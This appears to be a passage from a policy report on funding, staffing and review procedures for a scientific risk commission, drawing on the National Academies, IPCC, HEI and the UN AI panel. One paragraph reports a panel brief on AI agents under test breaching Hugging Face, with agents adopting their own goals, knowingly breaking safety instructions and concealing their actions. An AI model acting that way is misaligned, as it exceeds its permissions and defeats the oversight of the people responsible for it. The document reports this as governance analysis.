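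*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers between 2018 and 2022, and public or non-profit organisations funded 51%. Of the company-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These figures count only the funding that authors acknowledged, and the data end before most of the AI industry's recent growth. The higher citation rates are not evidence of bias, since companies may fund better work or supply more computing power.

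A commission could be exposed to corporate influence even if it takes no money from companies, because the research it reviews already depends on corporate funding. Its advisers may also have interests of their own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) identifies undisclosed commercial affiliations for five of the seventeen people who wrote a paper on how evidence should guide AI policy. Banning company donations would therefore solve only part of the problem. The commission would also have to record who paid for the studies behind its main findings and check whether those findings changed without the sponsored studies.

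### The National Academies' money

Two disputes at the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine show how private money can affect an advisory body. The Academies are private non-profits that advise the government under an 1863 charter. Federal agencies supply most of their budget, and foundations, individuals and companies contribute the rest.

In 2023 The New York Times reported that the Academies had accepted roughly $19 million from members of the Sackler family while advising the government on the opioid crisis. The family owned Purdue Pharma, maker of the painkiller OxyContin (KFF Health News, *Owners Of Opioid Maker Gave Millions To Body Advising Govt*). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, drew attention to a 2011 report that put the number of Americans with chronic pain at 100 million. The group considered the figure vastly inflated, and drug companies had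 used it in sales campaigns. The Academies also set up a committee on opioid prescribing around the time they received a $10 million Sackler gift. They removed four people from the committee before work began because of ties to opioid makers.

The Academies replied in their *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that they had frozen the money in 2019 and denied that it had ever paid for their advice on opioids. But more than 75 members, eight of them Nobel laureates, wrote to demand clear answers about how the Academies vetted their committees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*.

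Nothing here proves that a gift changed a finding, and the removal of the four panellists suggests that some safeguards worked. But an institution that depends on its reputation should not leave readers to learn about such a donor from a newspaper. The Culture Newspaper's *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment* reports that the Academy of Sciences also had to ask a court for permission to use about $30 million for other purposes and remove the Sackler name from the endowment. A new commission could avoid this by including a right to return or redirect the money in every gift agreement.

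In the other dispute, private money gave the Academies more freedom. EPA announced in 2025 that it intended to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Academies normally answer requests from agencies or Congress, but this time they decided to review the science using money from two of their own endowments. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called this a departure from their usual practice. They announced the study in August, and in September the National Academies (2025) reported that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

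*National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* (Harvey and Waldman, 2025) reports that Congress began investigating the National Academies' review of the endangerment finding before it was published. The chair of the House Oversight Committee called the review a "blatant partisan act". Meanwhile, the Academies' leaders were warning that they might have to lay off about 250 of their 1,100 staff because the government had cut research spending and cancelled contracts. The endowments had let the Academies choose a question the government had not asked, but most of their other work still depended on federal money.

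A government can also stop a report it has already ordered. In 2023, EPA commissioned the Academies to write a consensus report on how the effects of pollution combine with other threats to health, but it later ended the contract, and the Academies lost the funding partway through. In NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026), three environmental and legal groups complain that the agency gave no public notice or explanation, and they have requested its records. The groups have a side in the dispute, and EPA may have had reasons it has not published.

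### Where each kind of money is weak

The IPCC, which relies on voluntary contributions, has had a similar experience internationally. The United States was long one of its largest contributors. When the United States withheld its money in 2017, several other governments gave more. In January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving the panel. The IPCC's budget, about $7 million a year, is small enough for a few willing governments to replace a missing contribution, but American scientists' time and the American government's endorsement are harder to replace.

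Corporate funding can be as reliable as government funding, even though companies have a stake in the findings. Industry's payments to HEI barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while EPA's grants for the same programme halved. It probably helps that more than twenty vehicle and engine makers share the cost, so losing one would do little damage. This arrangement would be harder to copy for some catastrophic risks, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems and no industry is responsible for supervolcanoes. Insurers might be better sponsors for some hazards, since they lose money when disasters turn out worse than expected, although they also have an interest in how governments share the losses.

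Foundations have the most freedom to pay for work on distant risks, but few of them do. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the funding of work on extreme AI risks back to a small group of private donors and describes a community that remains close to its major funders. It also shows that philanthropic and commercial money can overlap. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, and became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after the institute's founder introduced him to the company's founders. A commission that counted such a donor as purely philanthropic would overestimate the diversity of its funding.

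The sums are also small relative to the illustrative commission's needs. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three grants for October 2026, ranging from $70,000 to $100,000. The fund's managers have advised wealthy donors on much larger gifts, including one of $3 million to launch an organisation in 2023. But the commission would need $3.3 million from foundations every year, and donors who enjoy starting organisations may not want to keep funding one in its fifth year.

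Several bodies have mixed these sources. HEI Energy, HEI's affiliate for research on oil and gas, comes closest to the illustrative commission. Its *Our mission* describes joint funding from government agencies, the oil and gas industry, and foundations, under a board with no ties to any of them. The shares need not be equal, and EPA's energy contracts alone brought in $5.1 million in 2025. The International Risk Governance Council, founded in Geneva in 2003 with support from the Swiss government, also took money from companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re. The International Panel on the Information Environment, founded in 2023 to assess research on misinformation and related problems, also draws on more than one kind of funder. These precedents show that mixed funding is feasible, but they are weaker evidence that it produces trusted findings because, unlike HEI, none of the three began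 with two opposed sponsors who each needed the other's agreement.

### Protecting a $10 million budget

If one of its three funding groups left, the illustrative commission would lose $3.3 million a year and have $6.7 million to spend, which would be painful but manageable. Matching grants would make a withdrawal more dangerous, though funders like them for the reason GAO gave, that each dollar brings in another. If the foundations had promised their $3.3 million only if governments paid the same amount, a government withdrawal would cost the commission $6.7 million and leave it with a third of its budget.

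The foundations could set a less strict condition by promising 50 cents for every dollar from anyone else. They would still give $3.3 million in a normal year, because governments and companies together give $6.7 million. If governments left, the foundations' contribution would halve to $1.7 million, and the commission would still have $5 million.

The reserve a commission needs depends on which work it wants to protect. Assume, again with invented figures, that finishing the reports already under way would cost $5 million a year for two years and that everything else could stop.

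| What happens | Income per year | Reserve needed to finish current reports | Reserve needed to keep everything going for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups stay | $10.0 million | None | None |
| One leaves | $6.7 million | None | $6.7 million |
| One leaves and another reduces its match | $5.0 million | None | $10.0 million |
| One leaves and another's grant lapses | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | $13.3 million |

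A reserve of $3.3 million would therefore be enough to finish the current reports even in the worst of these cases. The commission could realistically build this reserve itself, but saving 5% of its budget each year would take almost seven years, so it would be better to ask a foundation to provide the money at the start. A one-off gift may also suit donors who prefer launching organisations to maintaining them. As the greenhouse gas review shows, the commission could also use such money to study a question that none of its regular funders wanted to pay for.

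Caps on contributions would also help. If no funder could give more than 15% of its funding, the commission would need at least seven funders and would lose at most $1.5 million if one left. But the cap would give little protection if several governments cut their foreign spending in the same year, or if three foundations all depended on shares in the same technology company. The commission would have to count such donors together when applying the cap.

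Capping what each kind of funder can give is riskier. If HEI had required EPA's air pollution grants and industry's contributions to be exactly equal in 2025, it would have had to refuse about $3 million from industry just as government support was shrinking. A limit on the average over several years would give a commission time to find new donors before it had to turn existing ones away.

Pooling addresses a different problem, a funder's power to pick the subject. If companies paid into a common fund according to their size, and the commission alone decided how to spend it, none of them could offer money for a reassuring report on its own product, though they could still threaten to leave the pool. If outside managers chose the grants, as they do at the Founders Pledge fund, the commission would depend on one large funder instead of many small ones. It would do better to hold the pool itself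 and limit earmarked gifts to a small share of its income. Earmarked funding can grow quickly. HEI's accounts show that EPA's energy contracts rose from 18% of its income to 39% in a single year.

Long grants are less secure than they appear, as the Academies learned when EPA ended a multi-year contract. A five-year promise is worth much more if the funder pays each year in advance, must give a year's notice before withdrawing, and agrees to cover the cost of finishing any report it helped start. National budget rules may prevent governments from accepting these terms. If so, the commission should ask companies and foundations for the longer commitments and treat government money as annual.

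HEI renews its plan and its funding together every five years, which gives sponsors a regular chance to reconsider the whole programme. At a commission with less agreeable sponsors, they could also use the renewal to bargain over an unwelcome draft. If the grants were staggered, only one group of sponsors would be deciding whether to renew at any one time. Until the reserve was in place, the commission should also start fewer reports than a good year's income would allow.

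## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

A funder who can't edit a report may still influence it by helping to choose its authors. The UN's scientific panel on AI is a good recent case because governments openly disagreed about who should pick its members and then had to vote on the result.

### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel does not cover military uses of AI.

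In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes the negotiations over the panel, in which he represented 134 developing countries. These countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some way to guide how the panel ran itself. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, which fund much AI research, and to limit UN agencies to administrative support, because the agencies compete with each other for mandates and donations.

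Under the compromise, the Secretary-General ran an open call and proposed a list of 40 people, whom the Assembly then had to appoint. He had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees and balance the list by region and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That is about 65 for each place, although the *Open Call for Candidates* had said the work was unpaid. The Secretary-General chose 19 women and 21 men. The criteria were public, but with so many applicants they left much to his judgement.

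The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected to the panel itself, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to state institutions and a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, a government with doubts about one person could not withhold support from him without also withholding it from the other 39.

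### Who the members are

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, apparently Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows at least four more with positions in other businesses. One is the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank. Another is a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. In total, about a fifth of the panel has a current business role.

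The limit on nationalities worked as intended, and the members come from 37 countries, but their places of work are less varied. Only two members are American, but at least seven have their main posts in the United States. Of the eight from African countries, four hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and another runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

Researchers who move abroad may still know their home countries well, and a fifth of the seats is far more than Africa's share of the literature on existential risk. But people who work at the same few universities tend to share funders and assumptions. A commission that wanted a wider range of experience could limit how many members work in any one country, as well as how many are citizens of it.

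### Procedures and first publications

The resolution left the rules of procedure open. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke notes that the UN panel's leaders had to work out their own rules while also producing a report. At the appointment vote, Britain had urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

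The members elected two chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio explained their working methods to the Assembly in June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked and chose among seven working groups. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text. This openness makes it hard for one member to insert a favourable passage unnoticed, but it also gives employees of AI companies access to the discussion of every subject.

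The European Union's delegate raised this point, asking how the panel kept members' employers out of its internal deliberations and managed conflicts of interest in practice. In her closing reply, Ressa said that the panel had a varied membership, that members served in a personal capacity and drafted collectively, and that the panel stayed in contact with every region. She added that any member could challenge the wording or register dissent. These protections are useful, but none of them is a rule for when a member with a financial stake should withdraw from a discussion.

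The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. The report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The panel (2026) reported a "broad consensus" among its members but did not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa had told the Assembly that the need for agreement pulled the text towards the centre, so governments would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

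Critics responded within days. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. The panel had not published its members' declarations of interests either. They also objected that the report played down disagreements and relied on evidence from AI developers after warning about developers who assess their own products. They thought the report gave more space to catastrophic risks than to existing harms, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members.

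The complaint about declarations is the strongest, because candidates had to disclose their interests when they applied and the panel could easily publish that information. Tucker and colleagues said that the lack of published declarations is not evidence of capture, and one of them had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They also doubted whether the text would be safe from filtering by governments. The FAQ at least partly answers this by stating that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. But a UN technology office with its own policy mandate coordinates the secretariat, even though governments had wanted to spread that work across several agencies.

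Other critics objected to the report's content. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI left out the people who design the systems and set their objectives. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wanted the panel to name corporate ownership and the profit motive as its central finding. Its demand was partly an objection to the panel's mandate, because governments had told the panel not to prescribe policy.

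The first thematic brief followed on 21 September 2026 and dealt with a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the more serious worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not mean that more capable systems could be controlled.

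The brief also made conflicts of interest more pressing, because the panel was now assessing an incident at a single company, OpenAI. Some of its members worked for OpenAI's competitors, Google DeepMind and Meta, and another worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. These members might know more than anyone else on the panel about how to test AI agents, but they would also have an interest in whether readers blamed OpenAI or the whole industry.

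### Who should make the appointments

When governments nominate a commission's experts, they find it harder to dismiss its report as the work of outsiders, and countries with few famous scientists get a voice. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN nominated the advisory panel for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), although the report's independent authors had full control of its content. But governments may choose people who are loyal or whose careers depend on the state, as Ukraine suspected in Neznamov's case. They can also often dismiss the advisers they appoint.

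An independent board, like the one at the Health Effects Institute, keeps funders and ministers away from individual appointments. But board members are likely to appoint people they already know and respect, and someone still has to choose the board. This method also gives governments little reason to feel that the findings are partly theirs.

Scientific academies are good at judging whether a candidate is a serious researcher. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of academies, asks all its members to nominate candidates for its study panels. But academies elect their own members, usually after long careers in established disciplines, so they may overlook people in a young field or outside research altogether. Ressa, for example, would not be an obvious nominee. Countries with weak academies would also be at a disadvantage. Scientific standing is also not enough on its own.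 The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a panel however competent it is.

The UN combines an open call, one person's shortlist and a vote by governments. This method avoids some of these problems and lets in people whom no ministry or academy would have proposed. But it gives a great deal of power to whoever draws up the shortlist, and a yes-or-no vote on the whole list is a weak check on that power.

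The illustrative commission, with its three groups of funders, could also use an open call and let governments and academies nominate candidates alongside everyone else. An appointments board would choose the members. Funders would have no veto, but they could have a few weeks to object publicly and give their reasons. The board would have to respond to the objections but could still appoint the candidate. This would prevent a company from keeping out a critic without objecting publicly.

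### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Suppose a virologist on this commission owns shares in a vaccine maker. The first step is for her to declare the shares when she applies and update the declaration if she buys more or takes a consulting job. The UN panel's rules require this much disclosure, covering financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and after appointment.

Tucker and colleagues compare three bodies that differ in who can see declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database. WHO discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidentiality may encourage fuller answers, especially about family or debts, but it requires outsiders to trust the committee. A commission could publish the interests and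 their approximate size while withholding private details.

Disclosure doesn't change the virologist's incentives. Someone other than her or her friends on the panel should decide whether her shares matter for the work at hand. They don't matter for a report on asteroids, but they do if the commission is comparing vaccine stockpiles with other defences against pandemics. In that case she should recuse herself from the discussion and drafting as well as the vote, because a respected specialist can persuade the others long before anyone votes. The minutes should record her absence.

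The last step is to exclude people whose interests touch so much of the work that they would have to recuse themselves constantly. A candidate whose conflict comes from owning shares could also sell them. It is better to settle this before work begins than to lose an author halfway through a report. The US National Academies, for example, removed four people from their opioid committee before it started work.

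American law treats conflicts of interest separately from one-sidedness. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented. A later amendment sets rules for the committees that the National Academies use to advise the government. The Academies must publish the names of the people they choose and invite comments. They must also try to balance each committee as a whole and to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it promptly.

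Conflicts of interest and points of view need different remedies. A conflict is a personal stake in the outcome, and the usual remedy is to remove the stake or the person. Experts often form their opinions through years of work, so excluding everyone who has one would leave an uninformed committee. The remedy for differing points of view is to appoint people who disagree. The distinction matters in Bengio's case. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which Ressa described as an important source for the UN panel. Even if nobody suspects a financial motive, someone else should judge how far the panel relies on its chair's earlier work.

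### Scientists who work for companies

The European Union chose to exclude experts with conflicts of interest from the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. Rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) call for experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had argued for avoiding even the appearance of a conflict in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The case for a strict rule is especially good here because the experts' advice may lead to action against a particular company.

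A purely advisory panel has more reason to hesitate before excluding company employees. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, according to the UN panel's report. Their employees have seen training runs fail and know which safety tests are easy to pass. A panel without them might accept a company's published results without question, or worry about a problem that engineers solved a year ago.

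But appointing employees to the panel may not give it much of this knowledge. They usually have to keep their employers' secrets even when they serve on a panel, and they may hesitate to contradict the company that pays them. Oweke points out that some of the firms with employees on the UN panel have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. The UN had 65 applicants for each place, so it could probably have found four independent experts instead, though perhaps not four with recent experience of building the largest models.

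Recusal is a poor compromise for a panel that studies only AI, since almost every chapter could affect an AI company's business. It suits a broader commission better. An insurance company's volcano expert could step aside from a chapter on how governments should share disaster losses and still contribute to most of the report.

For AI, it seems better to hear from company scientists as witnesses than to appoint them as members. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could question an engineer about a failed safety test without letting the engineer help draft the findings. The panel should publish a list of these meetings, or the companies' influence will just be hidden. Companies could also send only their most reassuring employees. The panel could reduce that risk by asking several companies the same questions and talking to people who have recently left them.

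An exclusion rule also has to specify which ties disqualify a candidate. A ban on current employees would not cover Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a research laboratory, or a professor whose students depend on a company's computers. Excluding everyone who had ever taken corporate money would rule out too many people, because such ties are common in the field. The commission could bar current employees, directors and significant shareholders, and require others to disclose recent jobs and grants.

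### Whose values the experts share

A commission could follow all these rules and still appoint people who think alike. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that this is a serious problem in research on existential risk. It describes the field's most influential school as the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that moving beyond human biology has value. Total utilitarianism is the belief that we should maximise total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the belief that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

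These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk included a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

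Cremer and Kemp also object to who holds these views. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors supply a disproportionate share of its money. They worry that such a group will recommend policies that suit its own tastes. Their main example is *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. He considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century, yet he recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than a halt or delay, which people who never wanted the technology might prefer.

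Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the underlying values are rare is weaker than their tone suggests. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey measures what the general public believes, and the second is not a sample of risk researchers. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that far more work is needed on what people want from the far future. Other surveys they mention found some overlap between public intuitions and the experts' arguments, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

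Cremer and Kemp also consider the reply that scholars may explore unusual ideas because they don't make decisions. They answer that these scholars seek influence and have had some, for instance on a report by the UN Secretary-General. The reply would be even weaker for a commission, which exists to influence decisions.

Ord's alternative is for humanity to reduce the risks to a low level first, and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify all the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. This is a good objection to the broadest definitions of existential risk, but it matters less for the hazards that most of the proposed commissions would study. As they concede, almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and people with very different values can agree that human extinction would be bad. They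 also grant that an idea's unpopularity doesn't make it false, and argue only that it is dangerous to rely on one minority view when so much is uncertain.

They suggest separating the science of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A commission could do this quite easily. Its scientists would estimate how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill, and any judgement about the value of future generations would appear separately, with its assumptions stated.

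The suggestion also affects appointments. The UN's criteria for its AI panel covered expertise, discipline, region and gender, but not candidates' views about the risks. Critics who thought the report gave too much space to catastrophe were in effect complaining about that omission. The American requirement to balance points of view comes closer to what Cremer and Kemp want. The illustrative commission could ask each qualified candidate which of the eight dangers on its list other experts exaggerate and which they neglect. If all the likely appointees gave the same answer, the board should keep looking for candidates.

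## How evidence becomes a published report

A commission has to turn thousands of studies into a text that other people will accept. At the IPCC, governments set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line. Governments also requested the International AI Safety Report, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, but a chair and a team of independent writers decide all of its wording.

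### From outline to final draft at the IPCC

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Even the outline can be contentious. The early 2025 session that considered the outlines for the current reports ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on watching IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, De Pryck notes that governments have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this stage. Authors still have a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

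Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them and can add others known for their publications. Author teams should normally include at least two people from developing countries. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for one of the main volumes of the assessment that began to appear in 2013.

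Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second, and governments send further written comments on the summary. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot oversee material they wrote. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check which changes a government requested in writing and whether they were made.

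Governments "approve" the summary for policymakers of an IPCC report line by line, but they only "accept" the chapters behind it, which means they consider the chapters balanced and complete without having negotiated the wording (IPCC factsheet, 2021). The authors remain responsible for the chapters.

### How governments approve a sentence

Approving a summary usually takes one week, or two if the meeting is online. According to *Politics of approval*, governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens, which is probably hard on small delegations.

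De Pryck describes how delegates consider each sentence of the summary. If nobody objects, the sentence stands. If somebody does, the authors suggest other wording from the podium. When that fails, the chair can send the objectors to a "huddle" at the back of the room or, if there are many of them, to a "contact group" that may meet for days. One delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country lead the contact group. Any wording the group agrees on goes back to the full meeting. If the group can't agree, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote, but delegates dislike seeing their countries named there and usually prefer to have it recorded in the minutes. Governments can also agree to delete the sentence.

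The authors have some power too, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that delegates became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. However, authors can't threaten to resign over every sentence.

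De Pryck judges that most government comments make the summary clearer. Problems arise when a finding affects negotiations elsewhere. During work on another 2014 summary, several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income group and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers instead of for them.

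In return, the IPCC gets a text that governments find hard to dispute later and that campaigners have used as evidence in court. But a government can approve a report without endorsing everything in it. The United States joined in approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, then put on record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

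### The 2010 review

Despite this checking, the IPCC published a false statement about Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 assessment. The resulting criticism led to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies. It examined the IPCC's procedures, not its scientific conclusions. According to Princeton University's *Assessment Report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (2010), the reviewers called the process a success overall but wanted stronger procedures and more openness. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) reports that they also asked for new management, more attention to alternative views and better communication.

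Within two months, the IPCC had responded with decisions on unpublished and non-academic sources, on uncertainty and on correcting errors, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010). The IPCC (2011) revised its full procedures the following year. The rules now include a protocol for investigating possible mistakes. A new commission should have one from the start, because hundreds of reviewers can miss an error in a report of thousands of pages, and another round of comments might not catch it either.

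### The dispute over dates

The current IPCC cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024, governments agreed to publish its final synthesis report in 2029, but they have not agreed when to publish the three main reports that come before it. Some countries want all three in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a summit late that year (Keating, *Q&A*, 2026). Others say developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of a later date, according to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026), which covered the sixth failure in a row to agree on the dates.

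At that meeting, in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
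| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan points out that the IPCC selected authors only in August 2025, so finishing everything in 2028 would give them roughly three years. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest options would deliver only the first report in time for it. The other two would be ready only in time for the summit.

The dispute has spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans they thought favoured a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that an online meeting in December approved funds for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, said work could continue only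 "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026) describes the budget as only partial. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to attend the online meeting, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten had managed to take part.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, options 1 and 4 are already impossible, and the countries that wanted a later date will have got one without persuading anybody, because no decision was made in time. Meanwhile, scientists had to decide whether to volunteer for years of work without knowing when they would have to do it, as one complained in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*.

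A new commission could avoid much of this by writing publication dates into its founding rules and making last year's budget continue automatically if members can't agree on a new one.

### The arithmetic of approval rules

Requiring everyone's agreement is harder than it sounds. Suppose that 190 delegates consider a line and each has a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts the IPCC's actual membership at 195 countries, so the example is close to life. The chance that nobody objects is

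0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15.

If each delegate accepted 99 lines out of 100, only about 15% of lines would pass. For half the lines to pass, each delegate could object to only about one line in 275.

Suppose a line needs the support of 90% of delegates, as in Bressler and Alstott's plan. It fails only if at least 20 of them object. On average 1.9 delegates will object, and the chance that 20 or more will is about one in 100 trillion, so almost every line passes.

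An objection at the IPCC starts a negotiation, so the report doesn't lose 85% of its lines. The 15% is better understood as the share of lines that would pass without discussion, which helps explain why approval takes a week.

The bigger problem with the calculation is that it assumes delegates object independently. Governments with shared interests often act together. Climate Home News reported that in the 2025 talks on the timetable, European countries, Japan, Turkey, small island states and most Latin American and least developed countries supported the faster schedule, while China, Saudi Arabia and India opposed it. For example, 25 of the 190 delegates might form a bloc whose members always object together, to 1% of lines, while the other 165 still act independently.

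| Share of lines that pass | 190 independent delegates | 165 independent delegates and a bloc of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 15% | 19% |
| 90% must agree | Almost 100% | 99% |

The bloc makes lines slightly more likely to pass under unanimity, because 25 possible objectors have become one. But under the 90% rule, every line the bloc dislikes now fails, whereas almost none did before.

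Even if a summary loses only one line in 100, that line won't be random. A bloc of oil exporters might ignore most of the summary but object to half of the lines about fossil fuels, and the 90% rule would let it remove every line it objected to. The rule protects a report from a single stubborn government but not from an organised minority of more than 10%. If the 90% applied only to votes cast, low turnout would make such a minority easier to assemble. With 60 delegates voting, seven objections would be enough to remove a line.

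### The International AI Safety Report

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, a year after planning began. Bengio, the chair, has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people wrote the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to three sets of reviewers: senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers used comments where they thought appropriate.

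No government or company could block a sentence. However, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft, so the writers had to judge comments from businesses with a stake in the text. A commission that copied this model should also publish the comments and replies, as the IPCC does, so that readers can see what the companies asked for.

The two processes differ in most other respects too.

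| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About six years for the current cycle | About a year for the 2026 edition |
| Writers | Several hundred for one volume | More than 30 |
| Main sources | Mostly peer-reviewed research | Whatever the writers judge to be of high quality |
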